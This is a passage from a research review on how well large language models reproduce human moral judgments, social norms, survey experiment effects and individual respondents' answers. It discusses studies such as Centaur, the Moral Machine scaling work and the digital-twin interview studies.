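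Matthew Grizzard's team at Ohio State University compared 940 people's average ratings of 60 situations with ratings from GPT-4o and the GPT-3.5 model that Dillion's team had used (Ohio State University, *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment*, 2026). The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from the human ones in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts too favourably and bad acts too harshly. One model used nine different scores and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. A researcher could correct a consistent exaggeration with some human ratings, but could not recover the differences between acts that a model had given the same score. Similar ratings can also come with different explanations, as in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language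 models* (2026), where models judged a whistleblower's character much as people did but attributed different motives.

### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

In 2025, Schröder and colleagues tested whether models respond to the meaning of a scenario or only to its wording. They took 30 scenarios from the 2023 study and changed a few words in each to change its meaning a lot. One scenario described a person who had worked on "a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners", and in the new version the prisoners were rightfully convicted. 374 Americans rated either the original scenarios or the new ones. Four models received the same instructions, including Centaur, the version of Llama trained on responses from psychology experiments.

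People's average rating of the prisoner campaign fell from 2.60 to −1.35. GPT-4o mini's barely moved, from 3.86 to 3.81.

| Rater | Average change in rating | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
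| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Only Llama and Centaur kept a statistically significant correlation with people's judgments on the new wording. Centaur is Llama with extra training, which made little difference here. Schröder and colleagues concluded that models generalise from similar text instead of similar meaning, and that psychologists should not use them as participants.

The near-perfect correlations on the original wording are less impressive than they look, because the original acts were either clearly good or clearly bad. In 21 of the 30 scenarios, people's average ratings were between about −3.5 and −2 for the nine bad acts and between 2.5 and 3.4 for the twelve good ones. A rater who gave all the bad acts one score and all the good acts another would have a correlation of 0.99 with these 21 averages. The new wording moved many acts towards or across the middle of the scale,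 so telling obviously good acts from obviously bad ones was no longer enough for such a high correlation.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) replied in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* that many of the new scenarios made little sense. In one, someone "rescued a tree from an injured kitten", and in another, someone closed an elevator door before an elderly mosquito could get in. Participants found the reworded scenarios more confusing than the originals (average ratings of 2.70 and 1.45) and disagreed more about them. The team therefore wrote 72 coherent rewordings and had 727 Americans rate these along with the originals. Ratings from four models, including GPT-5, correlated with the human averages at 0.89 to 0.95 for the team's own rewordings and 0.97 to 0.98 for the originals. Both teams tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, so newer models cannot be the main reason for the better result.

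On Schröder's scenarios, the models' errors were 1.08 points larger for the new wording than for the old. Adjusting for how confusing people found each scenario reduced this gap to 0.63 points. Also adjusting for how much they disagreed reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant. Dillion and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable human ratings explain much of the failure. But with only 30 pairs of scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with no gap or with one as large as the original.

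Confusion does not explain the prisoner campaign either, because that campaign is easy to understand. Schröder's team had also told both people and models that strange descriptions were not mistakes. Dillion's new rewordings, by contrast, changed how much help or harm an act caused, how vulnerable the person affected was, and whether the act was intentional. The 2023 paper suggested that models can easily detect features like these. Together, the two tests suggest that models follow plain changes in harm and intention well but can miss a change when the sentence still resembles a familiar one. GPT-4o mini also made partial adjustments. When traps for stray cats became traps for rats, its rating rose from −3.96 to −1.59, while the human average rose from −2.78 to 1.24.

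### Everyday norms, and how a model can beat nearly everyone

The models' best results come from predicting social norms, such as how appropriate it is to laugh at a job interview or cry on a bus. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios. Each of 555 American participants rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked the models to estimate the average rating, so the study clearly tests how well they predict human verdicts.

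GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average human ratings ($R^2$ = 0.89), and GPT-5's accounted for 91% ($R^2$ = 0.91). The researchers also compared the models' errors with how far each participant's ratings were from the averages.

| Model | Mean absolute error, in points | People with a larger error | The same, with the model's estimates rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
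| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 had the higher $R^2$, so it was better at telling which scenarios people find more appropriate, but GPT-4.5 had the smaller error, so its ratings were closer to people's.

Beating almost every participant sounds superhuman, but people's own opinions are naturally some way from the average opinion. If ratings of a scenario follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected distance between one person's rating $X$ and the mean is

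$$\operatorname{E}|X-\mu| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

Strimling and colleagues report about 40 ratings per scenario and a median standard error of 0.32, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40 ≈ 2 points. A typical person's rating would therefore be about 1.6 points from the average. Anyone with a reasonable idea of the average could get closer by estimating it instead of giving their own rating. Averaging several people's ratings reduces the error in proportion to the square root of the number of people. By this rough calculation, GPT-4.5's estimates were about as accurate as the average rating of five or six randomly chosen Americans.

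The models estimated the average rating, while the participants gave their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard. That is plausible for belching in church, but participants who knew that others disagreed with them had no way to show it. The researchers suggest giving people and models the same task in future studies. The study shows that a model's estimate is a better guide to average American opinion than one American's own view, but it does not show that models know the norms better than people do.

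The models tended to make the same mistakes, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.60 between the errors of any two models. All four rated kissing at the movies much more appropriate than people did (at least 6.1, against a human average of 4.6) and mumbling there much less appropriate (at most 1.9, against 4.0). The researchers suggest that films and books make kissing in cinemas look more acceptable than it is, and that the models reacted to the negative sense of "mumbling" without accounting for its being less disturbing than talking aloud. Three of the models rated reading in church too low, perhaps because they interpreted it as reading a novel while people pictured a hymn book, but GPT-5 rated it too high. These explanations are guesses.

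Shared errors limit the gain from combining models. If four models made equally large but independent errors, averaging their answers would halve the typical error. With the error correlations in this study, averaging would reduce it by only about a fifth.

All the participants were American, which probably made their answers easier to predict. Dillion and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only 0.60 between GPT-4.1's predicted averages and the real ones on 36 questions about family values in 32 countries. Those survey results came out after the model's training ended, so it cannot have seen them in training.

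### Larger models and the Moral Machine

Larger models are closer to human moral preferences, but the improvement with size is slow. Takemoto (2026) measured this trend in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, using dilemmas based on the Moral Machine, an online game about whom a self-driving car should spare. The original game collected 40 million decisions from players around the world. Takemoto tested 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, counting a model with and without its reasoning mode as two configurations.

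The dilemmas vary nine factors, including the age, sex, social status and number of the people at risk and whether they are crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto estimated how much changing it, for example from elderly to young, changes the probability that a model spares someone. This gives nine numbers $a_1,\dots,a_9$ for the model, which he compared with the players' numbers $h_1,\dots,h_9$:

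$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(a_k-h_k)^2}$$

The distance $D$ is zero if a model weighs every factor exactly as the players did on average. Takemoto found that it falls with the number of parameters $S$ roughly as

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

A model with ten times as many parameters therefore has $10^{-0.10} \approx 0.79$ times the distance, a reduction of about 21%. Halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The formula predicts a reduction of about 56% from the smallest model in the study to the largest, a 3,700-fold increase in size.

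Size explains only half of the variation in distance (on a logarithmic scale), so a large model can easily be further from people than a smaller one. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models, so Takemoto had to use estimates. A model's release date made no difference once he accounted for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 and 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear.

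Models that reasoned at length before answering were closer to human preferences, especially among smaller models, but reasoning gave no consistent benefit in the survey experiments by Ahnert and colleagues. This may be because Takemoto's dilemmas supply all the relevant facts and require weighing them, while a survey respondent's traits often don't determine the answer.

Takemoto describes these results as showing that "moral judgment capabilities" improve with size, but the distance measures only how closely a model matches the average player of one online game. If players favoured people of high social status, a model that refused to take status into account would score worse without necessarily being a worse moral judge.

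### Choosing who gets a kidney

Players of the Moral Machine must always choose someone, but people choosing between two deserving patients are sometimes undecided. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are too. The study presented pairs of hypothetical patients who needed the same kidney to nine models from 2024 and 2025. The pairs came from earlier experiments that had recorded the choices of human participants, mostly laypeople from Western countries.

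In the first test, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and each model went through the same 14 pairs 60 times. When only age or drinking differed, the models usually chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. The models were much less consistent about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer of them. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of human choices went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% for the models.

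The comparison is a little unfair, since a person asked the same question 60 times would probably also repeat the same choice. Dickerson and colleagues reply that many users would consult the same system. If it always takes one side of a question that divides the public, those users may never learn that the other side is reasonable.

Indecision is a better comparison, because a single person can be undecided. When given the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most of the scenarios and the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models did, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" changed little for most models. People didn't necessarily choose the coin because they thought the patients' claims were equal. In Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), a Penn State news article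 about the study, Hosseini suggests that people may not want to be responsible for the decision. If so, the models may be more decisive partly because they have no such reluctance.

Models also combined the patients' traits more rigidly than people did. In another experiment, 289 people and the models compared eight patients who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People and models ranked the same two patients highest and the same two lowest. Among the other four, people generally favored younger patients but sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank frequently and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the rare drinker.

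The study tested the models' own verdicts, since the prompts asked them to choose a patient, not to predict what people would choose. A model that never flips the coin might still predict quite well how many people would flip it.

The researchers trained four small open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person. Training raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters, from 58.0% to 76.7% when it had to choose a patient, and from 45.2% to 65.8% when it could also flip a coin. A decision tree, a simple statistical method that learns yes-or-no rules, reached 77.6% and 64.4% with the same data. Qwen therefore gained no clear advantage from whatever it had learned about morality in its original training text.

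After training, the models did choose the coin, but more than 60% of their coin flips were for decisions where the person had chosen a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models cannot learn the finer points of human preferences. But it may be that no predictor could have done much better, because the models had no information about whose decision they were predicting, and two people can choose differently between the same patients. Without a measure of how often people repeat their own choices, there is no way to tell how close 77% is to the maximum.

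### Agreement where people are united and divided

Dickerson and colleagues also compared pairs in which one patient had the better claim on every count with pairs designed to divide opinion. In the clear cases, more than 90% of people typically chose the same patient, and so did the models. In the divided cases, most models often chose the patient most people had rejected. These models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and less to time on the waiting list. People were also willing to let having children make up for a criminal record, but models often did not.

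*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found a similar pattern in real-life dilemmas. The researchers grouped the dilemmas by how much people agreed about them and had models judge whether the main person's behaviour was acceptable. The models came close to human judgments only where people mostly agreed.

Part of this decline is arithmetic. If a share $p$ of people, more than half, call an act acceptable and a model always answers "acceptable", the total variation distance between the model's answers and the human ones is $1-p$. That is 0.05 if 95% of people agree and 0.45 if 55% do, so a model that always gives the majority verdict looks worse on divisive questions. Consistent with this, every model in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* came closer to the human judgments when the researchers raised the temperature from 0 to 1, which made the answers more random. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's distance fell from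 0.41 to 0.29. The kidney study is stronger evidence of a real difference in values, because the models there often gave the minority answer.

Models can disagree with people even when people largely agree with each other. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares how often models and people advise leaving when someone posts about their relationship online. Where at least half the comments on a post advised leaving, the models' rate was 0.17 lower than that of the top human comments. The gap was 0.34 where at least 80% of comments advised leaving, on posts describing situations such as clear abuse or a partner's affair.

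Some of the increase comes from how the researchers selected posts. They picked posts because commenters favoured leaving, which pushes the human figure towards its maximum, so any model that follows the community imperfectly will fall further behind. The study also concerns advice, and a model might recognise that nearly everyone would say "leave" but avoid saying so to a stranger after hearing one side of the story. Developers train assistants to be careful with such users, so the results may reflect that training more than what the models know of public opinion.

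Details that sway people may also have less effect on models. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), 20 people facing ambiguous dilemmas chose to break a rule 57% of the time in the basic version, and more often when the researchers added a reason to break it. Personal relationships had the largest effect, followed by emotional details and then good consequences, though this order is uncertain with only 20 participants. The researchers suggest that models, by contrast, give more weight to explicit practical justifications than to emotional cues.

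Models can partly predict where people will disagree. Dillion and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to estimate the standard deviation of people's ratings for each of 144 scenarios, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.53 with the real figures. As with survey questions, asking models to describe the spread directly generally gave a better match than sampling their answers, although the best way of asking differed between models. GPT-5's confidence in its own ratings was unrelated to the size of its errors in predicting the average rating, and GPT-4o mini made slightly larger errors when it was more confident. Errors were larger on scenarios where people disagreed, so asking a model how divided people are is probably a better way to identify unreliable predictions than asking how sure it is.

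## Predicting the results of experiments (2024–2026)

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to groups, show one group a message (the treatment), and compare its answers with those of a control group that did not see it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference beyond chance comes from the message. The model's task is to predict this difference, called the treatment effect. A model that rates every act too leniently will do badly on a survey of moral verdicts, but it may still predict how much a persuasive message changes people's answers.

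Suppose that people rate their support for a carbon tax from 0 to 100, and that two models simulate both groups.

| | Control group | Group that saw the message | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 55 | +3 |
| Model A | 64 | 67 | +3 |
| Model B | 53 | 52 | −1 |

Model A overestimates support by 12 points in both the control and treatment groups, so the error disappears when one average is subtracted from the other. Model B is within 3 points in each group, which would be excellent for a survey, but it wrongly predicts that the message backfires. If a model's errors in the two groups are $b_C$ and $b_T$, its error in the treatment effect is $b_T - b_C$. Only the bias that the groups share cancels out, so a model whose answers shift too much in response to messages will still get the effect wrong.

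### Seventy experiments simulated with GPT-4

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, recording their plans in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a flattering analysis later.

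The team gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the text shown in one condition of the experiment, and the survey question. GPT-4 estimated how that person would answer. The team repeated this for a representative set of simulated people in every condition and took the difference between the conditions' average answers as the predicted effect.

The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. The 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on an earlier version of the archive, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. It described GPT-4 as equalling or surpassing human forecasters, but the published version claims only that GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Pooled forecasts are still hard to match, because averaging cancels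 out much of the individual error. In a commentary on the study, Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology wrote that combining GPT-4's predictions with the human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

GPT-4 also matched people in a smaller test in which it forecast results directly. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. These figures come from a single experiment, so they are weak evidence of how well either model would do on others.

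Ashokkumar and colleagues' second archive contained 15 megastudies, which test many treatments on the same outcome, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower there, but again comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. A lower correlation does not have to mean worse forecasting. Every measured effect includes some sampling error, so even a forecaster who knew the true effects could reach a correlation of only

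$$r_{\max} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true effects and $s$ the size of the sampling error. If $s$ is 2 points, the limit is 0.89 when true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points and 0.71 when they have one of 2. Treatments with the same aim probably differ less in their effects than treatments from 70 unrelated experiments. That would make a megastudy harder for everyone, and it is why the comparison with experts is more informative than the correlation itself.

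Bickley reports that the accuracy of GPT-4's predictions was broadly similar across demographic groups, with some differences that favoured white and Republican samples. In survey tests by Shor and colleagues, which used different questions, GPT-3.5 was much worse at estimating Republicans' opinions than Democrats'. The two findings are compatible because a model can misjudge where Republicans stand on an issue and still predict how much a message will change their views.

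Good accuracy within each group also doesn't show that a model can tell which group a message will affect more. If a message moves men and women by about 3 points each, a model that predicts 3 points for everybody will be accurate for both, even if it has learned nothing about how they differ. Researchers test this with interactions, where the effect depends on a trait such as gender or ethnicity. The working paper's predictions had low correlations with the real interactions, according to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025).

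Cui and colleagues found a similar weakness when they replicated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. It recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, according to *The AI interviewer*. Some of this gap may come from the human data. An interaction is a difference between two effects, each measured on part of the sample. With two groups of equal size, its standard error is twice that of the main effect, so the human estimate is less reliable.

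### Training-data leakage

GPT-4 learned from a large part of the public internet, which includes reports of experiments, so leakage could explain its success. A model that had read an experiment's abstract could repeat the result without having learned anything that would help it predict the results of new experiments.

Ashokkumar and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 was recalling published results by separately analyzing the many studies that were not yet public when its training data ended. In the working paper, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.90 for these studies and 0.85 overall. If GPT-4 had relied on remembered results, it should have done clearly worse on the unpublished studies. Their slightly higher correlation probably reflects which studies happened to be in that group. Argyle and colleagues had similarly tested GPT-3 on the 2020 election, which took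 place after its training data ended.

This is strong evidence that GPT-4 did not need to have seen the results, though its training text may have included similar experiments. Researchers often test variants of published ideas, and the wording of a treatment usually makes its intended effect obvious. Predicting that a message about the benefits of vaccines will raise support for vaccines takes little knowledge of psychology. Human experts also forecast by learning from earlier research, so the possibility that GPT-4 did the same is no reason to dismiss the result. But the result doesn't show how well models would predict experiments with surprising outcomes.

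The same check is harder to run on newer models because their training data include more recent studies and many can now search the web, as Hewitt pointed out in Miller's *Social Science Moves In Silico* (2025). Hewitt suggested that researchers may need an archive of unpublished studies that have never been online. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid the web-search problem because researchers can run them offline. Ashokkumar and colleagues also found high correlations for several prominent open-weight models.

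### Why predicted effects are too large

According to Bickley, GPT-4 predicted effects around twice the size of the real ones. This overestimate doesn't affect the correlation. Such predictions can help a researcher choose the most promising message, but, like ChatGPT's feeling-thermometer ratings, they are a poor guide to how many participants to recruit. Detecting an effect half as large as predicted takes four times as many participants for the same reliability.

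If models always doubled effects, researchers could simply halve the predictions. The factor varies, though, especially for standardised effects, which divide the difference between the groups by the spread of answers within them. The usual measure is Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{M_T - M_C}{SD}$$

$M_T$ and $M_C$ are the average answers of the treatment and control groups, and $SD$ is the standard deviation within a group. If a message raises people's support by 3 points and their answers have a standard deviation of 25, then $d$ is 0.12. A model that predicts the 3 points correctly but gives answers with a standard deviation of 10 produces a $d$ of 0.30. If the model also doubles the difference, $d$ is 0.60, five times the real value. The GPT-5.4 simulations of Singaporeans reproduced about a quarter of the human standard deviation. With that spread, a model that predicted the difference between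 the groups exactly would still make $d$ about four times too large.

Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, attribute exaggerated effects to this lack of variation within groups, and trained a model called Chiron to give more varied answers. Because researchers rarely publish individual participants' answers, the team generated virtual respondents whose answers matched the averages, standard deviations and treatment effects published in 63 studies, and trained Chiron on those answers.

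On studies left out of this training, Chiron's average error in $d$ was 0.22, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for leading general-purpose models. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large, so the general-purpose models' errors were larger than almost any effect social scientists study. Chiron also correctly predicted the direction of 90.5% of the effects.

The comparison of effect sizes covers only 25 effects from eight studies, and an error of 0.22 is still too large to distinguish a small effect from no effect. Studies kept out of Chiron's training may also have appeared in the text used to pre-train the underlying language model. But the improvement is large enough to suggest that much of the exaggeration comes from the lack of variety in simulated answers, which suitable training can partly correct.

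### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

Researchers who simulate an experiment that nobody has run can't check the simulated effects against real ones. They can check whether the simulated answers resemble real answers, and may take a good match as a sign that the effects are right too. Li and Ji (2026) tested this assumption in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, with an international experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The experiment compared 11 ways of encouraging concern about climate change by measuring belief in it, support for climate policies, and action.

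GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku answered in the role of each participant. On a 100-point scale, their answers were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average, slightly more than the 23.0 and 23.7 points for two forms of regression, which learn from real participants' answers. The models' errors in the treatment effects were 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' 4.3 to 4.4. Most of the error in predicting one person's answer comes from differences between people, which are far larger than the effect of reading a short text. Accuracy on individual answers is therefore a poor measure of whether a model gets the effect right.

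Choosing prompts that gave realistic answers often made the predicted treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji selected prompts using only the control group, as someone planning a new experiment would have to. Showing the models the answers of similar respondents gave the most accurate individual answers in all three models, but increased the error in the treatment effect in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Prompting the models to reason from people's values to their beliefs and norms reduced the error in the effects in eight of the nine combinations, although it did not consistently improve the answers.

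Action was the hardest outcome to predict. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's answers and 0.75 with the prompt about values. Many people who worry about the climate do little about it, and the model's answers seemed to overstate how much people act on their beliefs. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the treatments to argue the opposite, the predicted effects on belief and policy support generally fell, as they should, but the effects on action followed no consistent pattern.

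All three models are small and cheap, and larger ones might make smaller errors. Still, the results help explain why GPT-4 did so well on survey experiments, where the treatment is usually a text and the outcome an answer to a question. In a field experiment, researchers change something in people's ordinary lives and measure what they do. GPT-4's predictions in the 2024 working paper had low correlations with the results of such experiments. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported better results, with accuracy of about 78% on 276 field experiments in economics. But accuracy and correlation are different measures, and a model could often identify the right conclusion while estimating the size of the effect badly.

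### Centaur and the psychology laboratory

Many psychology experiments ask participants to make a long series of small decisions, and predicting the results means predicting what each participant will do next. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Llama trained on data from such experiments. The dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments, on subjects from risk-taking to moral dilemmas. The researchers rewrote each experiment as plain text, starting with the instructions and then giving what the participant saw and chose in each trial.

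In one of these experiments, participants decide whether to plant trees that differ in their leaves and branches, and use the points they win to learn which trees grow best in which garden. For each trial, Centaur reads the record of the earlier trials and assigns a probability to each possible choice. Its score is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to the choice the person made, so lower is better. With two options, a model that gives each a probability of one half scores $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

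Centaur predicted the choices of participants whose data were not used to train it better than cognitive models, which are formulas that psychologists design for a particular kind of task. One of these, prospect theory, describes how people weigh possible gains against losses. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on whole experiments they left out of its training, including one that required planning several decisions ahead. It predicted people's behavior well in all of them, while smaller models and models without the extra training did so less consistently.

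Musslick (2025) points out that the evidence for Centaur came mainly from predicting the next choice in a record of real choices, which is easier than producing a whole series. In one of Musslick's tasks, participants choose between two options that pay off 80% and 20% of the time, and the odds swap after 50 trials. A participant's record shows the model when the person switches options, but a model that plays the task itself must detect the swap and adapt as slowly as people do to match them. Binz and colleagues had Centaur play at least one task without a human record, the two-step task, where one choice affects which options come next. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), the simulated players divided between planning ahead and repeating whatever had just paid off much as people do.

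Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur gets much of its advantage from patterns in a person's earlier choices and not from the task. If someone repeats their previous choice 80% of the time, a program that has learned only this habit would give that choice a probability of 0.8 and score 0.50 on average, far better than guessing, without any information about trees or points. Xie and Zhu found that Centaur outperformed the cognitive models on some tasks even when they gave it no task. On other tasks, it did worse than the cognitive models when they removed the earlier choices.

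Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best. They tried three versions:

- With the instructions removed, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- With false instructions always to choose the letter J, it again beat them on all four.
- With everything removed except the participant's choices, it beat them on two of the four.

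Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions, but their evidence is uneven. Even without the instructions, the record of the tree task describes each tree and the points it earned, so Centaur could work out most of the task. Centaur was also right not to follow the false instructions, because it is meant to predict a participant whose record shows them choosing other letters. The cleanest test is the version with only the choices, and its results support their conclusion on half of the tasks. Centaur predicted people significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it does use information about the task. Liu and Ding add that their results do not invalidate the general approach.

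When Centaur came out in July 2025, Binz said that it "needs to be externally validated by the research community", as Whalen reported in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*. He called it "probably the worst version of Centaur that we will ever have". The team planned to quadruple the training data and include more people from outside the educated, industrialised West. This general reply to doubts about the model doesn't address the shortcut. The team's best evidence that Centaur doesn't rely on the shortcut is its success on unseen experiments. But people also repeat and alternate their choices in new experiments, so a model that had learned mainly those habits would still do quite well on them. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) provides another reason for doubt, because Centaur handled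 the paper's reworded moral scenarios little better than ordinary Llama did.

Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. A 2025 news article in *Science* mentions critics who found that it could recall far more digits and react much faster than people can. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) suggests dropping the claims about cognition and using Centaur's predictions for practical purposes, such as tailoring medical advice or disaster warnings to particular people.

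For such uses, it is fair to draw on a person's habits, and a shortcut that predicts well may be good enough. But someone planning a new experiment has no record of the participants' earlier choices. Xie and Zhu's finding that Centaur does worse on some tasks without that record therefore matters more for forecasting experiments than the model's success without instructions.

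## Imitating particular people (2024–2026)

A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from detailed data on one real person and meant to answer as that person would. The personas in most silicon samples list a few traits that thousands of people share, while a twin's prompt may contain a two-hour interview or hundreds of survey answers. Researchers can compare each twin's answers with those of the person it imitates to test whether a model can predict individuals, not just groups.

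### Building a twin

Researchers usually make a twin without any additional training. They collect information from a person, paste it into the prompt of a general-purpose model, and ask the model questions whose answers they left out of the prompt.

Park and colleagues collected the information by interviewing 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, using a voice program built on GPT-4o. The program followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, which began with the person's life story and later covered subjects such as race and policing. It also made up about 82 follow-up questions per interview. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview,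 which let the researchers calculate normalised accuracy.

The prompt contains the whole transcript, an instruction to answer "exactly as this person would", and up to four questions with their answer options. Some versions add the person's other survey answers, except the ones the model has to predict. The researchers dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, because the model could have copied the answers from the transcript.

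*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires instead of interviews. The researchers paid 2,058 Americans to answer 500 questions over three waves in early 2025. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money, along with 16 classic experiments on biases in judgment and 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price. The twins' prompts included everything except the experiments and purchase decisions, which made up the 88 held-out questions. A fourth wave repeated those 88 questions two to four weeks later, and people's answers were 81.7% consistent with their earlier ones. The dataset is public, unlike Park and colleagues' interviews, which contain personal details that are hard to anonymise.

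### The 1,052 interviewed Americans

The first version of Park and colleagues' study, from 2024, used GPT-4o. Its twins matched 68.9% of people's General Social Survey answers. The people themselves repeated 81.3% of their answers when asked again, so the twins' normalised accuracy was 85%. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71%, and those given only a short self-description scored 70%.

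The 2026 version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The last column of this table is each share divided by 79.5%, the percentage of answers that people repeated.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, without a model | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

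A stricter measure than normalised accuracy would give a score of 0 for always choosing the most common answer and 100 for matching people's answers as often as they repeat them when asked again. On that scale, the demographic simulation would score about 5, the interview twin 50 and the twin with both kinds of data 67.

Some of the gain came from finding answers in the interview transcript. The researchers estimate that participants directly answered about one in ten of the scored survey questions during the interview, and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. The facts people mention seem to matter more than the way they talk, since replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. Deleting a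 random 80% of the transcript lowered it by only 2.3 points.

The 2024 version found that interviews were better than survey answers for building twins. On the General Social Survey, interview twins had a normalised accuracy of 85%, compared with 76% for twins built from people's other questionnaire and game answers. In the 2026 version, the interview and survey twins did equally well. That version used a different model and withheld only the answers to the questions being asked, whereas the 2024 version withheld every answer in the same category. Answers to neighbouring questions make prediction easier, so withholding fewer answers may explain some of the survey twins' improvement.

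Rich data also made the simulated population as a whole more realistic, although clear errors remained:

| | Demographic traits only | Interview and survey answers | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between pairs of answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
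| Size of experimental effects, relative to real ones | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The second and third rows show that the simulated people's opinions were too consistent. One of a twin's attitudes, or its place on the political spectrum, predicts its other attitudes better than it would for a real person.

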